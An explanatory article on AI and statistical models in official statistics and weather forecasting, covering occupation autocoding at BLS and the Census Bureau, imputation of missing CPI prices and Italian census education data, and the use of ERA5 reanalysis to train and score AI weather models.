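Measure mentions workers whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupations. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and 600 should count as firefighters and 400 as paramedics. A model that always picks the likelier code is right 60 percent of the time, but it codes all 1,000 as firefighters and none as paramedics. Human coders who guess firefighter in 60 percent of cases are right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but their totals come out at about 600 and 400. A confidence threshold above 0.6 avoids the problem by sending these cases to people. It does not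 help with a job title that means one occupation nine times out of ten, because the model assigns the likelier code high confidence and miscodes the remaining tenth of cases.

Coders need more information for such cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* on injury coding says that the narratives often contain too little, so coders have to call the employer. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure says that automation has given staff more time to contact companies and review codes. If so, automation also improves some of the codes that people assign.

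### Two designs at the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau has a similar task in the American Community Survey, a continuous survey of US households. People write down their employer, its kind of business, their occupation and their main duties. The bureau gives each person one of 271 industry codes and one of 570 occupation codes, and handles over 2 million of these written answers a year.

Clerks reviewed all cases until 2012, when the bureau introduced an autocoder to save money. According to *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026), the autocoder coded about 30 percent of cases. It looked up phrases in a dictionary built from clerks' past codes, and used logistic regression to choose between codes when several matched. If the probability of either code was below 88 percent, a clerk had to assign both. The autocoder's performance worsened over time as language changed and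 the quality of answers declined.

The bureau tried two replacements based on language models. Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*, describe a semantic search, which looks for the official job title closest in meaning to the answer. A language model turns the answer and every title in the bureau's indexes into vectors, or lists of numbers. The program then measures how nearly two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

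similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

A search for "firefighter" should rank "fireman" above "firewood cutter", although all three start with "fire". On 10,449 public records from 2019, this method found the best code for both industry and occupation 51 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the old process.

The bureau chose the other design and has used it in production since late 2025. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with two outputs, one for industry and one for occupation. The bureau built it on Llama, an open model from Meta, which it trained further on answers that clerks had coded in 2024. Because one model produces both codes, it can use each part of an answer to interpret the rest. For example, an employer called "Hospital" makes a healthcare job more likely. Its outputs are limited to the official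 lists, so it cannot invent a code.

With semantic search, the bureau can add a new job title to the index, and the program can find it without retraining. But the search can return a plausible wrong match and handles fine distinctions poorly. The classifier needs many good examples of each code, takes a long time to update and can code new jobs poorly.

The machine assigns both codes in 52 percent of cases, up from 28 percent, so clerks receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year. At the bureau's threshold of 0.82, the model's error rate is about 6 percent, the highest rate the bureau allows for its clerks.

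That 6 percent looks very low beside the BLS results, where people miscoded 32 percent of occupations. The classifications differ, and the 6 percent excludes the hard cases that the classifier passes to clerks. The reference codes also matter, because comparison with BLS's expert panel is a stricter test than comparison with ordinary clerks, whose coding habits the model has learned.

With this classifier, the bureau also now uses a model from an AI company to help count the people who work in AI. Meta has little direct control over the result, because the bureau runs the open model itself and its copy does not change when Meta releases another. Errors already in the model are a more realistic concern. Oh lists this as an unsolved problem at BLS too, because such models are trained on text that includes unfiltered material from the internet. Agencies in other countries are building coders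 on the same kind of model, so they could share these errors.

### Learning from its own output

As the machine codes a larger share of cases, an agency gets fewer new human codes. At the 2022 rate, people at BLS chose the nature code in about 14,000 of 281,000 cases. These were mostly cases that were hard for the model, so they were not a random sample.

At the Census Bureau, clerks see only the cases that fall below the confidence threshold. The machine fully codes about a million cases a year. If 6 percent of those contain an error, clerks will normally never see about 60,000 cases with mistakes. Lynda Laughlin, who heads the branch responsible, told the meeting Gerard reports on that agencies need to know where errors concentrate and how they affect the published statistics. The cases sent to clerks cannot provide this information because they exclude all errors above the threshold.

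As a safeguard, the BLS handbook tells staff to review every automatic code, and Boon and colleagues confirm that this happens. At the 2022 rate, staff review about 1.5 million codes a year. Approving a code already on the screen differs from choosing one, and BLS has asked its methodologists to study how suggested codes affect coders, according to another *Note to Reviewer*.

Both agencies have to decide what to train the next model on. The Census Bureau used only clerks' codes. This keeps the machine's mistakes out of the training data, but it also leaves out the answers that were easy for the old autocoder to code. The next set of clerks' codes will be skewed even more toward hard answers, because clerks now get less than half of the cases.

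BLS keeps the full range of cases in its training data by including codes that a machine assigned and staff reviewed. Such codes made up about 17 percent of the occupation codes in Measure's training data, which covered 2011 to 2015, assuming each year supplied a similar number of cases. The share is probably much higher now. In the 2024 *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, BLS expected the autocoder to recover from the switch to a new classification as "ongoing collection and coding" supplied more examples. The autocoder was assigning 83 percent of those codes at the time.

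This is harmful if reviewers catch too few of the errors. Suppose a new kind of job appears in 1,000 narratives, and the model gives all of them the same wrong code with high confidence. If reviewers correct 10 percent, the next model learns from 900 wrong examples and 100 right ones, so it assigns the wrong code with a probability of about 0.9. With a threshold of 0.82, the machine still codes every one of these cases, and the error continues. If reviewers correct 25 percent, the probability falls to 0.75, which is below the threshold. People then code all such cases, and the following model learns the right code from them. To end the error, reviewers have to correct a share larger than one minus the threshold, here 18 percent. A higher threshold therefore makes this kind of error easier to remove, but it also gives people more work.

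None of the published tests shows that retraining has made the BLS autocoder worse. Measure's test could not have shown it, because people coded all the 2011 cases before there was an autocoder. Going back to coding everything by hand would be a poor precaution, since on Measure's figures it would bring back more errors than it removed. Measure advises holding back a sample of cases and regularly reassessing the autocoder. People would have to code that sample without seeing the autocoder's codes, and it would have to include cases that the autocoder codes with high confidence.

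### Jobs that AI creates or changes

All US federal agencies that publish occupational statistics must use the same standard list of occupations. The Federal Register (2024) published the first call for comments on a revision that may come in 2028. Until the list changes, neither a clerk nor a model can give a new occupation its own code. After it changes, the model will need new examples, and the fall in automatic injury coding in 2023 suggests that getting them can take years.

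If a job title is unfamiliar, the model may give its chosen code a low probability, and the threshold then sends the case to a clerk. But a new title made of familiar words can mislead the model. Someone who writes "AI trainer" may correct a chatbot's answers, yet the model could give a high probability to the code for people who teach staff to use software.

Changes in a job are harder to detect when its title stays the same. A translator who used to write translations may now spend the day correcting a machine's. If the translator still describes the job as "translator, translates documents", the model will assign the correct code with high confidence, but the change will not appear in the statistics. A human coder would miss it as well. Only a question that prompts workers to describe their new duties, or a separate survey about the use of AI, would reveal it.

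Covid is a partly encouraging precedent. BLS noticed the new cases, had people code them and trained the model on the results. It could do this because nearly everyone used one of two words for the disease. Sending every answer that mentions AI to a clerk would catch many new jobs, though not the translator's. If agencies don't do something similar, new jobs will tend to end up under old codes, and AI will seem to have changed the mix of occupations less than it has.

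The Census Bureau changed its autocoder in late 2025, while economists were looking for AI's effects on employment. If the number of people in some office job changes between 2024 and 2026, part of the difference could come from the new coder. The old program takes only 20 minutes to run, so the bureau can check this by coding the same answers with both programs and publishing the differences for each occupation.

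## Filling missing data with models: US consumer prices and the Italian census

Autocoders can only code answers that people give, and agencies are getting fewer answers. In November 2025, 64 percent of households responded to the US Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, down from nearly 90 percent ten years earlier. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* calls the 2025 rate the lowest in recent history.

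The damage depends on how the missing people differ from the rest. If a share m of the sample does not respond, an average based only on respondents is off by

bias = m × (average of respondents − average of nonrespondents)

Suppose unemployment is 4 percent among respondents and 5 percent among nonrespondents. With a 90 percent response rate, an estimate from respondents alone is 0.1 percentage points too low, and with a 64 percent response rate it is 0.36 points too low. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BLS still met its precision goals for the jobs data. But precision concerns sampling error, so a survey can meet those goals while missing the same kind of people every month.

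### From a gap to a value

An agency imputes a missing answer by finding comparable cases and predicting the value from them, as with the care assistant's pay. It can use their average, fit a regression, or copy the answer of one similar person, called a donor. *Methodological aspects from use cases in Machine Learning techniques for early imputation* (Barragán Andrés, 2024) lists all of these among the agencies' traditional methods. The agency then marks the value as imputed, so that users can tell it from a real answer. Machine learning changes how the value is predicted but not the other steps.

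In this invented example, two of five care assistants have not reported their weekly pay:

| Worker | Reported pay | Gaps filled with the average | Gaps filled from random donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| B | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| C | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| D | missing | $500 | $400 |
| E | missing | $500 | $600 |
| Standard deviation | $100 | $71 | $100 |
| Apparent standard error | $58 | $32 | $45 |

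Average pay is $500 in every column. But filling the gaps with the average gives two workers exactly $500, which makes pay look more equal than it is. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are, falls from $100 to $71. Filling the gaps with donors' values avoids this because those values vary as much as real answers do.

The last row shows the typical sampling error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of workers. Treating all five values as observed gives $32 or $45 instead of $58, even though no data have been added. With random donors the true figure is about $62, because the random choice of donor adds variation. Statisticians can correct for this by imputing several times with different draws and adding the variation between the results to the margin of error.

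Even a more accurate model has this problem, because its best guesses vary less from person to person than real answers do. A poster by Istat, Italy's statistical agency, describes a program that picks the best machine learning model for each column of a survey. The poster lists as future work a method that better preserves the variance.

All these methods usually assume that people who did not answer are like comparable people who did. If well-paid care assistants tend to leave the question blank, the values in both filled columns are too low, and readers could not tell this from the table.

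### Borrowed prices in the US consumer price index

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the consumer price index (CPI) from roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services and 8,000 rents a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). When its staff cannot get a price, BLS fills the gap using fixed rules rather than AI.

BLS assumes that the missing price has moved in line with similar ones:

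p(t) = p(t − 1) × R(t)

Here p is the price and R is the ratio of this month's prices to last month's among comparable items whose prices staff collected. If a carton of milk cost $4.00 in a Denver shop last month and other milk prices in Denver have risen 1 percent, BLS imputes $4.04. BLS's *Imputation* (2025) calls this home-cell imputation, where a cell is one type of item in one area.

If the home cell contains no collected prices, BLS uses the price change from other cells. *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025), a chart from the investment firm Apollo, defines this different-cell imputation as using the same item in other areas or related items in the same area. If this is also impossible, BLS carries the last collected price forward.

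Different-cell imputation used to be rare. BLS has figures for 2019 and 2020. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports its rise during 2025, and BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) covers the months since November 2025.

| Period | Different-cell share of imputed prices |
|---|---|
| March to October 2019 | 6–9% |
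| March to October 2020 | 10–16% |
| February 2025 | 9% |
| July 2025 | 32% |
| August 2025 | 36% |
| November 2025 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 38% |

Different-cell imputation has supplied between 37 and 40 percent of imputed prices since December 2025. Its share of all prices is smaller, a distinction missing from The Deep Dive's headline, *US Government Cuts Force A Third of CPI Data to Be Based on Estimates*. If a fifth of all prices were missing, for example, different-cell imputation would supply less than 8 percent of the total.

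The rise followed cuts in collection. BLS's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) says that the agency stopped collecting prices in Lincoln and Provo in April 2025 and in Buffalo in June. It also suspended about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas. In an email to economists quoted in NewsNation's *Inflation data threatened by government hiring freeze as tariffs loom*, BLS blamed a staffing shortage and said the cuts would last until the hiring freeze ended. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, estimated that the agency had lost 15 percent of its staff. Collecting fewer prices leaves more cells empty, so BLS has to fill them with prices from elsewhere more often.

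To estimate the effect, BLS recalculated inflation from January 2019 to May 2025 without the three cities. On average, annual inflation differed from the published rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the rounded rate was a tenth of a point higher in 14 of the 77 months and a tenth lower in 11. The average is probably this small because positive and negative differences cancel out, since differences of under a hundredth would rarely change the rounded rate. The test also did not cover the larger cut, the 15 percent elsewhere.

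BLS did not measure the effect on individual areas or items, where borrowing does the most harm. If the price of milk rises by 3 percent in Denver and 1 percent elsewhere, a missing Denver price filled in from elsewhere rises by only 1 percent. Cities then look more alike than they are, as the care assistants did.

### An October without prices

A federal shutdown stopped most price collection from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Every cell was empty, so BLS could apply only the last rule. According to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency carried September's prices for goods and services and April's rents forward to October. It published no October index for most categories.

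For goods and services, the error lasted only a month, because the prices collected in November captured the whole change since September. Rents took longer. BLS surveys each rented home in its sample every six months and converts the six-month change into a monthly one:

I(t) = I(t − 1) × [rent(t) / rent(t − 6)]^(1/6)

I is the rent index. Copying April's rents into October made the ratio 1, so the index did not change that month. Later months were calculated from that figure, so the index stayed one monthly increase too low until April 2026, when BLS surveyed the same homes again. The measured change in their rents then covered twelve months instead of six, so the formula gave about twice the usual monthly rise, which corrected the shortfall.

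BLS later recalculated the rent index using other methods, including averaging the neighbouring months and projecting past trends. For March 2026, the published annual increase was 2.6 percent, while the other methods gave 2.8 to 3.1 percent. In April, once the new rents were included, every version gave 2.8 percent.

BLS knew that carrying prices forward tends to understate inflation when prices are rising. It kept to the rule partly because it could not change and test its software in time, and partly because a last-minute judgement might have looked like manipulation. That worry was reasonable, since the president had removed the head of BLS that summer. Following the fixed rule protected the agency's institutional independence but introduced a predictable error.

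CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026) reports that prices rose by 0.4 percent in October 2026, but that there was no official annual rate because the figure for October 2025 was missing. In *October Inflation Comes in Warm* (econjared, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein estimated the missing figure as the geometric mean of the September and November indexes (the square root of their product) and got an annual rate of about 4 percent. BLS uses the same approximation for seasonal adjustment.

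Bernstein tested the method on about ten years of data, and its estimates came very close to the published figures. But in those years BLS had measured the neighbouring months normally. The November 2025 index lacks a month of rent increases, which makes the estimate for October slightly too low and the 4 percent slightly too high, probably by less than a tenth of a point. Annual rates from November 2026 to March 2027 will be slightly too high for the same reason.

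The shutdown also left a two-month gap in the household spending survey that determines how much each item counts in the CPI. BLS chose to adjust the weights of the households it had. BLS's *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* includes advice from an expert panel that found this reasonable. For highly seasonal goods, such as turkeys, the panel thought accuracy would require a more sophisticated method, and it named a neural network as one option.

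### Education levels in the Italian census

Istat has tested a neural network on a much larger gap. Italy held its last traditional census in 2011, and the new one surveys only about 5 percent of the population. Istat estimates the education level of the other 95 percent, in eight categories from illiterate to PhD, using school and university records, the 2011 census and the survey answers.

The official method is log-linear imputation, which Di Zio, Filippini and Rocchetti (2019), in *An imputation procedure for the Italian attained level of education*, describe. It starts from a table that counts people by education, age, citizenship and other characteristics. Many cells in such a table are nearly empty, so the model smooths the counts. It writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms for single characteristics and for selected combinations of them. For a person with characteristics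 x, the probability of education level i is then

P(i | x) = n(i, x) / n(x)

where n(i, x) is the expected number of people with both and n(x) the expected number with characteristics x.

Istat draws each person's level at random with these probabilities. Always picking the most likely level would classify more people correctly but distort the totals, as with the firefighter/paramedics.

*Multilayer perceptron models for the estimation of the attained level of education* compares this procedure with a neural network that has two layers of 128 units and makes random draws in the same way. The test used 312,813 people in Lombardy whose education the 2018 survey had recorded. Istat divided them into five groups, trained on four, predicted education for the fifth, and repeated this until it had a prediction for everyone. It ran the network once with the variables that staff had prepared for the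 official models and once with nearly raw data, such as exact age and country of citizenship.

| | Log-linear models | Network, prepared data | Network, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given the right level | 72.1% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| Average error in a level's share of the population | 0.08 points | 0.10 points | 0.12 points |
| Average relative error in a level's size, Italians | 1.9% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
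| Average relative error in a level's size, non-Italians | 8.6% | 24.4% | 15.5% |

The last two rows come from one of the five parts. More than a quarter of people were assigned the wrong level, but the share of people at each level was off by only about a tenth of a percentage point because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The network's main advantage is that it saves work. It replaced three separate models and did about as well on totals without the staff's preparation.

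For small groups the official models were clearly better. Non-Italians made up less than 9 percent of the test data, and Istat has less information about them. The network with raw data overestimated the number of non-Italians with PhDs by 80 percent, compared with 14 percent for the log-linear models. The network's overall accuracy looks slightly better, but someone using it to study highly educated immigrants would get a very wrong answer.

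Istat's published figures for 2018 and 2019 came from the log-linear models. Before Istat could use the network, it had to account for sampling weights and find a way to calculate a margin of error, for which there was no established method. De Fausti, Di Zio and colleagues (2022) have since worked on adding the weights.

Barragán and colleagues propose a solution to the second problem. The agency splits its sample at random many times. Each time, it trains a model on one part, measures the model's errors on the rest, and scales them up to estimate the error in the population total. In a simulation with a population of 1,000 and a sample of 100, a model that left out a relevant variable still had less than half the mean squared error of the standard estimate. So imputing values for people outside the sample can make totals more accurate, and the agency can measure the improvement.

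This works because the agency chose the sample at random. The held-out people can represent those the agency never contacted, but not people who refused to answer. The method therefore suits Italy's unsurveyed 95 percent better than the 36 percent of households missing from the US labour force survey.

### Why an imputed value cannot confirm the data

An imputed value contains no new observation. The $4.04 carton of milk agrees perfectly with the other milk prices in Denver because BLS calculated it from them. This is the case where r = 1 in the averaging formula, so adding such values does not improve precision. The same is true of the 211 imputed scores in the US government's 2026 ranking of occupations by AI exposure.

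Imputation can also remove a real relationship. For people with school records since 2011, Istat's official model uses their previous education level, age, citizenship and school attendance, but not their sex. Suppose that among students who are alike in these respects, women finish their degrees more often than men. The model gives both the same probabilities, so the difference disappears from the imputed records. A researcher who treated those records as observations could conclude that there was no difference, based on a very large number of cases.

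Statisticians can properly test a nowcast when the full data arrive. But Istat does not survey most Italians in a given year, so it can test its predictions only on the people in its sample.

### Data cleaning that removes real change

Automated data cleaning can replace values that respondents did report. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics*, Johnson and Williams describe two approaches. One trains a model on data that staff have already corrected, as in the Spanish editing pilot. The US tax authority used this approach to improve the industry codes on tax returns. The other looks for unusual patterns in the raw data, which can reveal kinds of error that staff have never seen.

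Both can mistake real change for error. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 firms of equal size. Turnover grows by 2 percent at 990 of them and by 400 percent at ten that sell a new product, so average growth is 6 percent. The figures from those ten firms look like the result of misplaced decimal points. If a cleaning program replaces them with the growth typical of similar firms, the average falls to 2 percent and the statistics omit the growth from the new product.

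Leaving unusual values alone would be no better, since some are typing errors and a single error can distort a total. The important choice is how the agency handles a value after the program flags it. The agency gains an observation if a clerk phones the firm, but loses one if the program substitutes its own prediction. Next year's model may then learn from the "corrected" data that such growth is an error.

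## Weather reanalysis as both training data and yardstick for AI forecasts

Weather records have large gaps because, at any given hour, most of the ocean and nearly all of the upper air have no thermometer nearby. Meteorologists fill these gaps with a physical model of the atmosphere, which they keep close to the available observations. The resulting gap-free reconstruction of past weather is called a reanalysis. The most widely used one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. Nearly all leading AI weather models were trained on ERA5, and researchers often judge the models' forecasts against it too.

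### Correcting a forecast with observations

Data assimilation is the step that combines the model with the observations. It starts from a short forecast and corrects it towards what instruments measured:

x_a = x_b + K(y − Hx_b)

Here x_b is the background, a forecast for a few hours ahead, and y is the set of observations. H converts the forecast into the readings the instruments would give if it were right, for example by interpolating between grid points to a station's location. The bracket is therefore the difference between the actual and predicted readings. K, the gain, sets how much of that difference is used to correct the forecast, and x_a is the corrected estimate, called the analysis. In practice x_a, x_b and y are long lists of numbers, and K also spreads each correction to neighbouring places.

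For one temperature, the weight K given to the observation is s_b²/(s_b² + s_y²), where s_b and s_y are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) gives the values assumed in ERA5 for temperatures near the ground as 1.5°C and 2°C, so K is 2.25/6.25, or 0.36. If the model forecasts 20°C and a thermometer at the same place reads 23°C, the analysis is 20 + 0.36 × 3, or about 21.1°C. If the two errors are independent, the analysis has a typical error of 1.2°C, smaller than either the forecast's or the thermometer's. But the forecast still gets nearly two thirds of the weight, and where there is no observation at all, the analysis is the same as the forecast.

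ERA5 gives hourly values from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF made it with one fixed version of its physical model so that model upgrades would not look like changes in the climate. The number of observations used rose from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to 24 million in 2019, so the earlier values depend more on the model.

### AI models that learned from ERA5

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, reducing the squared difference between the model's predictions and ERA5. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast up to ten days ahead. *Verification against in-situ observations* (2023) points out that GraphCast and two similar models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, were also evaluated on ERA5, and concludes that such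 scores test how well a model approximates the physical model behind ERA5. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because ERA5 also incorporates millions of observations a day. WeatherBench 2, a benchmark from 2024, also scored models on the kind of data they had been trained on.

ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, has been in operation since February 2025. According to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then on operational analyses for 2016 to 2022. ECMWF produces these analyses, the real-time counterpart of ERA5, with newer versions of the same physical model. ECMWF scored AIFS mainly against its operational analyses for 2023, which also supplied the starting point of each forecast. Testing on a year outside the training data does not guard against an error present in the analyses both before and during 2023.

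AIFS v2 replaced this version on 12 May 2026, the same day ECMWF upgraded its physical model, according to ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System* page. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 percent when it started from the upgraded analysis. The increase came from a change in ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere, not in the atmosphere itself. Further training on the new analyses restored the lost accuracy, except for a small loss in the Arctic.

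Researchers outside ECMWF still rely on ERA5 as well. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires their AI components to train only on ERA5 and then scores them against it. The organisers acknowledge that observations poorly constrain some of ERA5's variables, including rainfall. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (November 2026) also used ERA5 as both the starting point and the yardstick.

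### A false warm spell in Ethiopia

An AI model does not reproduce every error in its training data. Christensen and colleagues noticed that on about 7 percent of mornings from 2014 to 2016, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were far colder than ERA5, by up to 5°C. GraphCast was closer to the truth. ERA5's temperature near the ground jumped on those mornings, but its temperatures for the soil surface and the air higher up did not.

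ERA5's temperature errors around Addis Ababa came from a group of weather reports taken at a different time of day from the forecast they were meant to correct. ERA5 discards any reading more than 7.5°C from the forecast, which usually removed these reports, but they passed the check when the gap was slightly smaller. With only 20 to 30 observations covering an area about 700 km across, a few wrong ones could raise ERA5's temperatures across the whole region. On the worst days in Addis Ababa, ERA5 differed from GraphCast by about 3°C, while its own uncertainty estimate was about 0.5°C. The operational analysis had the same fault.

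GraphCast could not predict on which mornings the bad reports would get through. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome in such cases, so a false 5°C jump on 7 percent of mornings should make its forecasts about 0.35°C too warm every morning. Christensen and colleagues found a small, systematic loss of skill in the region. If ERA5 had been 5°C too warm every morning, GraphCast would probably have learned the whole error, and comparing its forecasts with ERA5 would not have revealed it.

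### How shared errors change a score

Call the forecast's error e_f and the analysis's error e_a. Subtracting the analysis from the forecast removes the true value, which both contain, and leaves e_f − e_a. If both errors centre on zero, squaring this difference and averaging over many cases gives

apparent squared error = s_f² + s_a² − 2r·s_f·s_a

where s_f and s_a are the typical sizes of the two errors and r is their correlation. The forecast's true squared error is s_f².

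Suppose s_f is 1 and s_a is 0.5, so the true squared error of the forecast is 1. If the errors are independent, the apparent squared error is 1.25, and the forecast looks worse than it is. If r = 0.6, the apparent squared error is 0.65, which is 35 percent too low. The two effects cancel when r = s_a/(2s_f), here 0.25. A constant bias shared by the forecast and the analysis does not affect the score, because the difference between them stays the same if both are 1°C too warm.

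This does not change the ranking of models if all their errors are equally correlated with the analysis, unless the forecasts are so good that their errors are smaller than r·s_a. The ranking can be wrong when the correlations differ. A forecast with s_f = 0.9 and r = 0 has a true squared error of 0.81 but an apparent one of 1.06. It is more accurate than the first forecast but appears much worse, because the first forecast's apparent squared error is only 0.65.

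The effect is smaller for longer-range forecasts, because their errors grow and the analysis error does not. With s_f = 4 and everything else unchanged, the apparent squared error is 13.85 instead of 16, only 13 percent too low.

### Forecasts judged by their own centre's analysis

Meteorologists faced this problem long before AI. A weather centre's analysis starts from a background forecast by its own physical model and keeps part of that forecast's error. In the temperature example, the analysis keeps 64 percent of it, which makes the correlation between the forecast and analysis errors 0.8. Checking the background forecast against the analysis gives an apparent squared error of 2.25 + 1.44 − 2.88 = 0.81, about a third of the true 2.25. The apparent error is zero where there are no observations, so the forecast looks best there. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of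 observations* (2023) warns that this correlation exaggerates forecast skill, especially a few hours ahead.

*HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. It compares scores for ECMWF's physical ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points, on a measure where lower is better. For temperature near the ground one day ahead, the ensemble scored 0.41 against ERA5 and 0.30 against ECMWF's operational analysis, which is 27 percent lower. Five days ahead, the scores were 0.61 and 0.55, a difference of 10 percent. This fits the formula, though some of the difference must come from errors in ERA5, which is older and coarser than the operational analysis.

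The distortion can be small. *Skill of Long-Range Forecasts of Ocean Wave Spectra from the Navy ESPC* (2025) compares US Navy wave forecasts with the Navy's own analysis and with satellite measurements. The two comparisons gave largely similar results, but the forecasts consistently correlated more strongly with the Navy's analysis.

A second analysis from the same centre is a weak check on ERA5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports broadly consistent results with ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. But both analyses use versions of the same physical model and many of the same observations, and Gupta and colleagues expect the difference between them to understate ERA5's true error.

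### Scores against weather stations and balloons

Observations provide a better test, and AI models generally look worse against them. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven models with 458 weather stations in India. Average errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45 percent larger against the stations than against ERA5. All the models except Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on data from many sources, generally did best against ERA5.

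Larger errors against stations than against ERA5 do not prove that the models inherited errors from ERA5. A thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast gives the average for a grid cell many kilometres wide, so even a perfect forecast would differ from the reading. Comparing how the models rank against stations and against ERA5 is more informative.

*RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts for 2025 and more than 10,000 stations. The table gives typical errors in °C for temperature near the ground. Both comparisons use the same forecasts.

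| Model | Day 1, ECMWF analysis | Day 1, stations | Day 10, ECMWF analysis | Day 10, stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 0.90 | 2.28 | 2.58 | 4.16 |
| Aurora | 0.84 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 4.03 |
| FengWu | 0.84 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.90 |
| FuXi | 0.87 | 2.29 | 2.31 | 3.90 |
| GraphCast | 0.89 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 4.28 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.03 | 2.46 | 3.28 | 4.74 |
| Stormer | 1.26 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 4.25 |

On day 1, AIFS ranks fifth against the analysis but first against stations, while Aurora falls from joint first to fifth. By day 10 the order is the same in both columns, apart from a tie for first place. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since shared errors matter most when forecast errors are small. But the top five on day 1 differ by less than 0.1°C. The stations are also all on land, mostly in North America and Europe, while the analysis covers the globe, so the rankings may change because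 some models do better over land. ERA5 differs from these stations by 2.14°C, so most of the day 1 error is present before the forecast begins.

The choice of reference matters more for record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted cases in 2022 when the temperature in a grid cell exceeded its 1979–2017 record for that month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 such cases and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. A record forecast that is correct according to one dataset is therefore often a false alarm according to the other.

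Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, two AI models that Google had adapted to ECMWF's operational analyses. For forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better than the physical ensemble and WeatherGen 21 percent better when measured against the operational analysis, but both did worse than the ensemble when measured against ERA5. An earlier AI model trained only on ERA5, which they tested on the year 2020, clearly beat the physical ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the operational analysis.

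WeatherNext 2 was 10 percent better than the physical ensemble, and WeatherGen 7 percent better, when checked against readings from 5,778 stations. The AI models' advantage is therefore real, but less than half as large as it appeared against the operational analysis. Part of the decrease may come from noise in the station readings, which adds to every model's error and makes percentage differences smaller. The stations are also not fully independent, because both analyses had already assimilated their data.

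ECMWF's tests also support the AI models. Moldovan and colleagues compared AIFS with its previous version, using weather balloons and surface stations among other data, and found improvements of around 4 to 6 percent overall. AIFS forecasts of daily rainfall at stations were about as accurate as the physical model's forecasts with one day less lead time, although AIFS predicted too few days with more than 10 mm. Clare and colleagues compared AIFS v2 and the physical model with satellite measurements of wave height and found that AIFS v2's errors were about 10 percent lower.

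### AI inside the analysis

Until recently, AI models replaced only the forecast and still needed a physical model to supply the starting point. HealDA, developed by Gupta and colleagues at Nvidia with US government researchers, also replaces data assimilation, the step that produces the starting point. It estimates the state of the whole atmosphere in under a second, using 24 hours of satellite and other observations. ECMWF's physical system needs about an hour on roughly 1,800 computers to prepare the starting points for its ensemble.

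HealDA was trained to match ERA5, so it has learned to reproduce ERA5's errors along with the weather. Its developers acknowledge that the quality of ERA5 largely limits its performance. Forecasts that start from its analyses lose less than a day of skill compared with forecasts that start from ERA5. Near the ground, its analyses appear about as close to ERA5 as ECMWF's operational analyses, but this is partly because HealDA smooths out small details, which reduces squared error without making the analyses more realistic.

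HealDA's developers compared six-hour forecasts with measurements taken after the period the assimilation had used, to get a more independent test. Forecasts from HealDA had slightly larger errors than forecasts from ERA5. The developers also warn that small changes in scoring can shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, when a 24-hour gain takes about a decade of conventional model development. The published scores for Huracan, a competing system, use only its own analysis as the reference, which HealDA's developers consider too smooth to be fair.

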